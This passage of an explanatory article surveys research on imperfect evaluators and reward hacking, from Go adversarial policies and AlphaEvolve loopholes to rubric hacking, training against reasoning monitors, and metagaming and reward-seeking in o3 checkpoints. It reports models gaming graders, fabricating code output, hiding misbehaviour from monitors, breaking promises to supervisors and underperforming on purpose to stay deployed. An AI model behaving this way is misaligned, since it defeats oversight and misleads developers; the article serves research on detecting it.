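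Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 candidates per question. In only six, all of which involved writing code, answers in the top eighth by score were less likely to be right than the average answer. One reward model did best with two candidates, and its accuracy had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, choosing between even two candidates gave worse results than taking a single one, and the worst of them lost 17 points. The study doesn't establish why code was different, and 32 candidates are too few to reveal the late declines that Yano and colleagues found. These results are fairly reassuring for an agent that chooses among eight commands, provided somebody has tested the evaluator on the kind of work the agent does.

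### Repeated attempts at an imperfect test

Many coding agents generate programs until one passes the tests, instead of ranking candidates. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this approach on two sets of simple programming problems. They accepted the first program that passed each problem's standard tests, then checked it with a much larger set of hidden tests. One program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

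For a given problem, the first program to pass the tests is as likely to be right on the hundredth attempt as on the first, so more attempts can't raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that are right. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. For several of them, this limit was lower than the accuracy that GPT-4o, a stronger model, achieved with one attempt.

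Across a set of problems, accepted programs become less likely to be correct as the number of attempts grows. The generator solves the easy problems within a few tries, so later acceptances come mostly from hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose a generator writes a correct program 50% of the time on easy problems and 1% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Every correct program passes the tests, but so do 5% of wrong ones. If the agent gets one attempt per problem, 87% of the programs it accepts are correct. If it can keep trying until a program passes, it accepts one for every problem, but only 56% are correct. It solves more problems in total, 56% instead of about 26%, but the harm from the additional wrong programs can outweigh that gain. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, one attempt per problem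 gives a small net benefit and unlimited attempts give a large net loss.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. When they set the penalty for a mistake at four times the reward for a success, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even without counting computation. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would solve most of these problems on the first attempt, but the argument applies to any generator working near the limit of its ability with tests that miss some errors. It also supports letting an agent give up, because thirty failed programs are evidence that the problem is hard for the agent, which is a reason to distrust the thirty-first if it passes.

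### Finding the errors of superhuman Go programs

These failures all happen by chance, because drawing more candidates turns up more overrated ones. A search can also look for an evaluator's errors directly, as research on Go shows. KataGo, an open-source Go program of the AlphaZero type, plays far better than any human when it uses search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, rewarding it only for beating that copy. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running with enough search to play at a superhuman level.

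The opponent's most effective strategy is to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then gradually surround the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The opponent wins by exploiting this error rather than by playing Go well. A strong amateur learned the strategy and beat top Go programs with it, without a computer's help during the games.

Extra search helped only partly. The opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo ran 10 million searches per move, far more than is practical in normal play. Search can correct the network's misjudgment of a position if it reaches later positions that the network judges correctly. Here the network misjudged the ring for many moves in succession, so most lines of play ended in positions with the same error, and averaging thousands of their evaluations didn't remove it.

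KataGo's developers then added positions from these attacks to its training, and the new version largely withstood the original attack. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new opponents that beat the improved KataGo 91% of the time (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). A version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining lost 81% of games to a new opponent, and one built on a different kind of neural network lost 78%. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The extra training had taught the program to recognise particular rings, but not to judge in general when a ring is in danger.

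This is a demanding test, since each opponent learned from a huge number of games against its target. An agent choosing among eight drafts puts far less pressure on its evaluator. The Go results show that an evaluator can be excellent by every ordinary measure and still make serious errors, and that fixing the known errors may leave similar ones in place. They don't show how often these errors would occur in normal use. Training a generator against an evaluator makes this kind of pressure more likely.

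### AlphaEvolve's loopholes

Evaluators that are ordinary programs rather than neural networks can also have exploitable errors. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects such as dense packings of shapes. A language model generates variations on the best programs found so far, and a scoring program written by the user runs each one and rates the result. The next round starts from the high-scoring programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied the system to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

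The search also found loopholes, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never going below zero, but a scoring program may check it only at a finite set of points. The search can then find a function that is positive at every checked point and negative in between, with a better score than any legitimate answer. In other cases, scoring relied on a cheap language model, and the search exploited its unreliable answers.

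In its usual mode, AlphaEvolve writes programs that each search for the best object they can find in perhaps 100 seconds, so one call to the language model can lead to millions of candidates. A search that large is likely to hit a gap that eight drafts would almost never hit.

Making a score easier to search can also move it further from the goal. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the touching pairs is the obvious score, but it treats pairs that nearly touch the same as pairs that are far apart. Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a score based on the distances between cylinders, which improves as the cylinders get closer to touching. But a good score then no longer means that the cylinders touch, so somebody has to check the final arrangement separately.

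*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, leaves the mathematician to design scoring programs that reflect the intended mathematics and to prove that a pattern holds beyond the tested cases. Mathematicians have an advantage over most users of agents because they can state exactly what they want and check the winning candidate by other means. For one construction, Georgiev and colleagues had a second AI system write a proof and a third translate it into Lean, whose checker doesn't depend on AlphaEvolve's score.

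## What happens when the generator learns what the evaluator rewards?

Training a generator on an evaluator's scores makes a generate-and-test loop more efficient, because the generator proposes fewer candidates that would fail. It also teaches the generator to make mistakes that the evaluator accepts. The harm depends more on whether the generator can find and repeat the evaluator's errors than on how often the evaluator errs.

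### Moving the test into the generator

Bennett and Dietterich analysed test incorporation in ordinary programs, where programmers can rewrite both the generator and the test. For example, a naive route-building program proposes any next step, then tests whether the current location allows it. A better version proposes only allowed steps, so it no longer needs that test. Programmers can sometimes repeat this until no test remains and every candidate is guaranteed to be a solution.

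Test incorporation can also happen while a program runs, if the program records each candidate that fails and never proposes it again. Reinforcement learning similarly passes test results back to the generator, but a neural network generalises from them, so it can learn to avoid classes of failing candidates that it has never tried.

This efficiency makes a program less flexible. A program that tries every whole number can solve a new equation if someone replaces the test, but one that produces only the solution to the old equation can't. Programmers also need to see inside the test to gain this efficiency. Someone opening a combination safe can't do that, so they can only avoid trying the same combination twice.

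Bennett and Dietterich hoped to derive every general search method from generate-and-test in this way. Hill climbing, which keeps taking steps that improve the current solution, was a counterexample. It reliably finds the best solution only if the problem has a single peak, and neither the generator nor the test contains that fact on its own.

Removing the test doesn't make these programs less accurate, because any candidate that passes it is by definition a solution. A learned agent's evaluator only estimates a candidate's true value, so a candidate can pass its test without being a solution.

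### What a pass is worth after training

Suppose 20% of a generator's candidates are good, and the evaluator accepts all the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Developers then train the generator until it proposes only candidates that pass. The table shows two possible results, per 100 candidates.

| | Good | Bad, rejected | Bad, accepted | Accepted candidates that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
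| Before training | 20 | 76 | 4 | 83% |
| After training, same mix | 83 | 0 | 17 | 83% |
| After training, mix shifts towards errors | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30% |

If training keeps the original ratio of good to bad candidates among those that pass, the generator becomes far better, succeeding 83% of the time without any check. But the evaluator, which used to catch 95% of the bad candidates, now catches none, because the only mistakes left are ones it can't detect.

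But nothing in training keeps the mix of good and flawed candidates constant. A flawed candidate that passes earns the same reward as a good one, so if flawed ones are easier to produce, the generator can shift towards them. The evaluator accepts both, so this shift can't be detected from its scores.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this shift. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training from a verifier described earlier.) Let p be the share of answers that the evaluator accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the evaluator never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 60%. The reward goes up, but correct answers fall from 40% to 32%. For small changes, correctness falls whenever

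p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p).

Errors that the evaluator accepts can reinforce themselves. As the generator produces more of them, they receive a larger share of the reward, which strengthens them further. In the paper's simulations of a simple choice task, correctness rose when 10% of accepted answers were initially wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong.

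Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The evaluator checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The team first trained the model on a mix of correct answers, copied hints and failures. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The team designed the task to make cheating easy, so the experiment shows how severe the problem can be but doesn't measure how often it happens.

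They also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and rewards look the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. Detecting these errors requires outside information, such as an independent check of a sample of the accepted answers.

### Training against seven imperfect evaluators

Researchers can usually measure the true value of only a few of a model's attempts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where a program computes it for every attempt. The model must explain the decisions of a gate, a set of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's use of tools. The rules depend on ten features, such as the user's role, where the data is going and whether it contains credentials. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can check them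 all and find exactly which features determine each decision.

The model writes two to four sentences, and the program scores the features they cite. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that matter to the decision. Recall, R, measures how fully the explanation covers a minimal set of features that is enough to settle the decision. The true value is

2PR / (P + R),

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from the experiment cited eight features, of which only three mattered. It had a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/8, so it scored 0.55.

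The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact score, and separately against seven imperfect evaluators. At each step, the model wrote eight explanations of one decision. Training then made explanations that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. This comparison is the core of GRPO, a common training method for language models.

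Before any training, the team audited evaluators on prepared explanations of known quality, so the audit didn't need a trained generator. Some explanations were faithful, some cited every feature, and some cited only irrelevant ones. The team measured each evaluator's selection error, counting a tie as half an error, and its bias, which is the average score minus the average true value. An optimistic evaluator has a positive bias.

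The table gives results on gates the model had not seen in training, where its true value started at 0.731. Two values in the last column come from two runs.

| Evaluator | Its flaw | Selection error | Bias | True value after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.667, 0.639 |
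| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | Randomly misreads which features the model cited | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | Same | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | Same | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.641 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | Confuses similar features | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.844, 0.806 |
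| Language-model judge | Relies on a model to read the citations | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.865 |

These audit figures come from a second audit, which the team ran after the training runs in the table, to include the outdated evaluator and the judge. In the original audit, the sufficiency evaluator already had a selection error of 0.208, and the outcome-only evaluator had an error of 0.504, about the same as a coin toss.

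Arunkumar and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. The model *hacked* the sufficiency and recall-only evaluators by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. In one run, the sufficiency evaluator gave a score of 0.940 while true sufficiency fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score had raised true sufficiency to 0.871 on average. The explanations didn't get longer as they cited more features, so a developer watching their length would have missed the padding.

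The outcome-only evaluator gave the model little feedback. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight explanations in a group usually got the same score, which left nothing to learn from. The model didn't change in 137 of the 150 training steps.

Random misreading weakened the feedback, but the noisy evaluators' scores fell even faster than the true value, so a developer would at least have seen that something was wrong.

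The outdated, coarse and language-model evaluators were mostly harmless. The outdated one scored good explanations much too low but mostly ranked them correctly. The language-model judge initially scored explanations too high, so the team expected the model to hack it and was surprised by the result. The judge's low selection error in the audit predicted the outcome better than its high initial scores did, though this was a single run.

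The paper concludes that optimistic evaluators do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same selection error, after adjusting for the share of steps that changed the model. Without that adjustment, optimism doesn't look worse in these runs. Compared with training on the exact score, results were about 0.18 lower with the recall-only evaluator and 0.21 lower with the evaluator that had 15% noise, though both had the same selection error. The clearer danger is that an optimistic evaluator's scores don't show this drop. The final score from the recall-only evaluator was 0.974, compared with about 0.5 or less from the noisy one.

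The team repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and other variations. The same four outcomes appeared, and optimism now looked worse than noise even without the adjustment, with losses of 0.12 for the recall-only evaluator and 0.02 for 15% noise. The sufficiency evaluator did damage in all ten comparisons, but the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. The team tested several possible reasons for the smaller loss, including numerical precision and how much of the model they trained, but none explained it. The audit can therefore be used to predict the kind of failure, but not its severity.

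The generator's ability also mattered. One model lost almost nothing to the sufficiency evaluator at first, but lost 0.09 with more preparatory training. A generator may have to be fairly competent before it can exploit an evaluator, so a test with a weak model can give false reassurance.

The padding habit carried over to real access-control policies that the model had never seen. There the hacked model cited nearly every feature and got the highest average score of any version, 0.779 against 0.728 for the model before training, although the gap could be due to chance. The score is exact only in that it applies its formula without error, and the formula can still reward indiscriminate citation.

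### Learning to satisfy a rubric

Most open-ended tasks have no exact score, so developers often write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each question. A language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions.

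GPT-4o-mini served as the weak evaluator and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of three more capable models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, provided reference judgments but was not used in training. On answers written before training, the weak evaluator agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong evaluator agreed on 92% in both fields.

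Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the evaluator now credited but hadn't 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject.

| Exploitation rate | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evaluator | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong evaluator | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

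The rise in the rate of wrongly credited criteria is more informative than its starting level. An evaluator that errs at random will also credit some criteria wrongly in each new answer, but this alone wouldn't make the rate climb. With the weak evaluator in medicine, the panel judged that two thirds of the criteria newly credited by the end were not met. The rate climbed similarly for models two and four times larger.

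The model's decline also showed up on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. With the weak evaluator, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong evaluator, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The team used language models to sort about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into three types. In 36%, the answer met only part of the criterion, for example by giving a drug's dose but not its main side effect when the criterion asked for both. In 35%, the evaluator credited something the answer never stated but seemed to imply. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point. The weak evaluator made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that a better evaluator makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

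Asking three frontier models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no evaluator, the *self-internalisation gap*. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers. They then compute how probable the same model finds each answer with and without the rubric. The gap is the average, per word-piece, of

log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric).

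This measure is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric as it would with the rubric. In effect, it measures how far the generator has internalized the test.

Within each run, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak evaluators, the gap stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the evaluators' own scores kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. It can't reveal a bad rubric, though, because its target is answers written to the rubric.

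The rubrics were a problem. After training with the strong evaluator in medicine, a panel of three models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The panel rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Their average length had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

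About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and only 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. As with the padded explanations of gate decisions, the model raised its score by adding material that the scoring couldn't penalise.

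The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either. Their instructions put long answers at a disadvantage by naming conciseness as one of five qualities to rate and telling the judges to count false claims. The team also ran each configuration only once. Still, the drop in rated accuracy is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste, and it occurred even though the evaluator used in training agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria.

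### When evaluator errors do little harm

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of evaluator errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but wrongly accepted answers can stall or ruin training if the model can learn to produce them.

Random errors are often tolerable because they partly cancel out. Suppose an evaluator accepts good attempts with probability t and bad ones with probability f, and its errors follow no other pattern. Good attempts then earn an average reward of t and bad ones f. Training compares attempts with each other, so its effect depends on the difference, t − f. An analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) found that the model improves if the difference is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Filtering candidates also works if the difference is positive.

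In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short programs. They grouped the attempts at each problem and randomly reversed all the test results in some groups, so that failed tests counted as passed and passed tests as failed. Reversing 20% of the groups cancels the signal from another 20%, which leaves about 60% of the average training signal. At that level, the model's final score was within one percentage point of its score with accurate tests, although the uncertainty allows a loss of nearly three points. The loss was about two points at 30% and substantial at 40%.

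Plesner and colleagues chose at random which results to reverse each time, so the model had no pattern to exploit. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the results. A model with 30 billion parameters worked nearly as well as real tests, with a best score of 0.871 against 0.900, but one with 4 billion reached only 0.704. Each was a single run, and the two evaluators differed in more than their error rates.

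Tolerance of reversed rewards also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues in which one model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of rewards reversed, compared with 76% when none were. Another model collapsed with 30% reversed, although the simple analysis predicts only slower learning at that level.

Errors with a pattern can be much worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on arithmetic with an evaluator that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. With an accurate evaluator, according to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the word was "Certainly", it stalled at 64.3%. The model began its answers with the word and mostly kept reasoning normally, but it earned full reward whether or not the result was right, so it had little more to learn. When the word was "python",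 accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model learned to write code instead of working through the sum, then made up the code's output.

The evaluator's initial error rate did not predict whether training would collapse or only plateau. Training could collapse even if the evaluator accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In another test, an evaluator that accepted near misses unevenly around the correct answer caused a collapse. One that accepted them evenly caused only a plateau, even though it made more errors in total.

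Error rates measured before training can also quickly become outdated. When the evaluator accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the model learned to get close, so by about step 50 the evaluator was accepting nearly every wrong answer.

Rejecting correct answers did less harm in these experiments. When the evaluator rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the model stopped using the mark and then learned normally. Gupta and Joshi found that wrongful rejections can still slow learning and lower the final accuracy.

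A model can learn to exploit an error only if it produces the error often enough by chance for training to reinforce it, and if the error earns more reward than the alternatives. A version of the keyword rule that applied only half the time was not worth exploiting. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study by Zhang in which programming tests with gaps raised the reward by about eight points without affecting accuracy on new problems. The wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common over 800 steps. In contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that a language-model judge would accept stock openings in place of answers, and a model trained against it ended up writing "Thought Process:" as its entire output 94% of the time.

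This evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of evaluators for agents on long tasks, where a model has more chances to find an error it can exploit.

### Training against a monitor

An evaluator can also be a *monitor*, which reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. If developers penalise flagged reasoning in training, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by misbehaving without writing about it, and the monitor gives both the same score. Training can therefore teach a model to hide its reasoning even without any intention to deceive, because the reward alone favours reasoning that omits the misbehaviour. Arunkumar and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025),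 who observed this kind of concealment under strong training pressure.

A clean report from such a monitor is then weak evidence of good behaviour, just as a pass is weak evidence once a generator proposes only what passes. Developers who want to keep learning from a model's reasoning therefore have a reason to leave the monitor out of training, even though they lose one way to correct the misbehaviour it finds.

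## Do trained agents come to aim at the evaluator itself?

A generator can exploit its evaluator without any knowledge that the evaluator exists. Suppose a coding agent earns reward when its program passes a set of tests, and it has learned to add a marker that makes the test software skip the hard tests. This can be just a *habit*, which the agent repeats because training reinforced it. The padded explanations in the previous section may also have been just a habit. But language models are also trained on a lot of text about how developers train and test language models, so a model could infer what its evaluator rewards and act on that.

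*Metagaming* is reasoning about how one is being graded or watched when that is not part of the task as described. *Reward-seeking* is acting on beliefs about what the evaluator rewards. This research usually calls the evaluator the *grader*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of a partly trained model. The user asked for an odd number, but a block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number.

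None of the three implies another. An agent with the test-skipping habit may never have reasoned about graders. A metagaming agent can conclude that it is probably in a test and still do what the user asked. A reward-seeker doesn't need to metagame if the prompt describes the grader. It also has no reason to cheat if it believes the grader rewards honest work.

A reward-seeker is hard to distinguish from an agent that shares its developers' aims, because the two behave the same way wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They behave differently only when the grader is wrong, absent or unable to affect anything the agent cares about. If developers find a reward-seeker misbehaving in a test and train it to stop, it may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in that kind of test.

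Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, which can vary between kinds of task. Their definition covers an agent that wants approval for its own sake (the *grader-optimiser* of the next section) and one that wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding retraining.

### Metagaming during o3's training

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, in which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of the company's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning that aimed to make the model more capable, before any safety training.

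A passage of reasoning counted as metagaming if it concerned "feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario". It counted even if the model was wrong about those mechanisms or hadn't decided whether it was in training, in a test or in real use. In one task, where the instructions forbade using code for calculations, the model considered running code within its private reasoning, noted that someone might inspect the record, and obeyed. In another, it gave private answers to a survey and then had to send a copy to a safety board. It considered whether a hidden evaluation would compare the two versions.

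The model wrote that it was in an alignment test in 2% of alignment tests before this training and 20.6% after it, although the training included no such tests. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense, which another model identified by reading the reasoning, rose on both kinds of test.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming. In a task that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The model also didn't become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly, so it seems only to have raised the question of whether it was being tested more often.

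Growth in the model's awareness of the test also depended on what was at stake. In one question-and-answer test, the model found out that scoring *above* a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Its awareness of the test grew during training in this version, but not in the version where scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment and the model had no such reason.

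Misbehaviour did not rise in step with metagaming. In the survey task, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions started high and ended about the same. OpenAI found no sign of a generally malicious character, and successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training tasks.

OpenAI then compared the last of these checkpoints with the released version of o3, which had gone through safety training. In a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In the log task, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the later training had given the model better reasons for behaving well or had taught it not to write its metagaming down, a form of concealment that can also result from training against a monitor.

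In the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. An agent that lowers its score to stay deployed isn't seeking a high score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* therefore treats reward-seeking as one of several related motivations, along with wanting strong reinforcement for each individual action and wanting deployment regardless of reward.

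Metagaming was very rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent and in about 0.03% of model turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. The two samples came from different models.

How often a model writes about its grader is a poor measure of reward-seeking, however. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit the behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so they must have taken some of those actions without writing about the grader. A model can also write about its grader but choose its actions for other reasons. To find out whether a model's beliefs about the grader drive its choices, researchers have to change those beliefs and see whether the choices change.

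### A model built to please reward models

Anthropic had already tried this on a model designed to be a reward-seeker. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contained chocolate, even where it didn't belong, and to Python code with names written likeThis instead of like_this.

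The team first trained a model on made-up news articles, research abstracts and company memos that described the biases as fact. This alone hardly changed how often the model's answers showed the biases. The team then used examples and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases, leaving the other five out of this stage.

After the second stage, the model exploited the remaining five biases substantially more often, even though nothing had reinforced them. If it had only learned 47 separate habits, it would have had no reason to do this. It also exploited biases it first encountered in the prompt. In one test, the prompt contained a question about a solar panel and several news articles, including one claiming that reward models favor code blocks. The model put a pointless code block in its answer.

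Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal this objective, then had four teams investigate it without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the training data found the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not. The search was probably easier than a real one would be, because the training data explicitly described the biases.

The experiment shows that rewarding a model for exploiting some of its evaluator's errors can teach it to exploit any error it knows of. It doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because Anthropic taught the model about the errors and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them.

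### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published a way to measure reward-seeking in models not built for the purpose. They start with a choice that has no right answer, such as whether a Python program builds a list in a single line (a *comprehension*) or in a loop that adds one item at a time.

They then write thousands of artificial documents, such as blog posts, memos and academic papers, in which OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to comprehensions. An equal number describe another authority that prefers loops. This authority can be the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The documents never show an AI system acting on these preferences, because the model could then simply imitate that system.

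One copy of the model trains on these documents. A second copy trains on a set with the preferences swapped, so that the grader wants loops and the other authority wants comprehensions. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, which mention none of this. If f is the use of comprehensions, G the grader and D the other authority, then

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers not-f − rate of f when G prefers not-f and D prefers f.

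If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both authorities and negative for one that follows the other authority instead of the grader.

The team added the opposing authority to stop models from inferring what one authority wants from what another wants. Their early experiments described only one authority at a time, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and switched to comprehensions. A model that cares only about users might similarly guess that users like whatever the grader likes.

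Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but capable models tend to recognise this as a test. One model sided with the users, reasoning that graders would reward it for doing so, which made its reward-seeking look like loyalty to users.

When averaging several features, the team uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of the rate p. Otherwise a feature found in almost every program, or in almost none, could barely contribute. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 10% counts as 2.4, and a rise from 50% to 59% counts as only 0.36.

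To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. The version trained to please the grader, for instance, showed an 81-point gap in favour of the grader over the users. On three other sets of tasks, though, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team points out that the original model already leaned that way and that this version had learned its role least well. If that explains the result, the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more reliable than the size of the gap in either version.

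### What the gap showed

The team applied the method to four o3 checkpoints, using 36 retrained copies of each. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever other authority it was compared with. The gap between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. The growth in the gap favouring the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and all four checkpoints came from a single training run.

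Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the growth, including longer reasoning and better absorption of the documents by later checkpoints, and found that none adequately accounted for it. The flat results for the other authorities don't fully rule out better absorption on their own, because it would enlarge an existing gap but leave a near-zero gap unchanged.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack by editing the test files in programming tasks. This training raised the average gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. This ranking matches Redwood's independent judgement that gpt-oss-120b took to reward hacking more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and choosing comprehensions has nothing to do with cheating. In gpt-oss-120b,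 reward hacking evidently came with a much broader sensitivity to the grader, though it can also be a narrow habit.

The team then had the model choose between honesty and finishing the task, instead of between programming styles. The model can complete its task only with a certain tool, but it must first promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

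| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference, in points | 16 | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so that belief did not make it dishonest. The model usually broke its promise, but it did so only 9% of the time once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the opposite. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The documents described situations much like the promise test, so they may have influenced the model more directly here than in the experiments on programming style.

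These beliefs are artificial, and some are implausible, such as a strict policy from OpenAI's leadership on quotation marks. Training on the documents may also change the model in other ways. The team had to adjust its documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in another model could mean that the model never adopted the beliefs. More capable models may notice that someone has planted a belief.

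The o3 checkpoints also preceded safety training, so the 87% wasn't measured on the model that people used. Safety training might remove the dependence on the grader or only hide it, and OpenAI's mixed results on metagaming are consistent with either. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b, a finished model that OpenAI released, already had an average gap of 33 points on comprehensions, which hints that some dependence remains after safety training. Kimi K2.5's gap of 2 points is harder to interpret, since a model from another company is probably less influenced by OpenAI's graders.

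### Grader awareness in Anthropic's models

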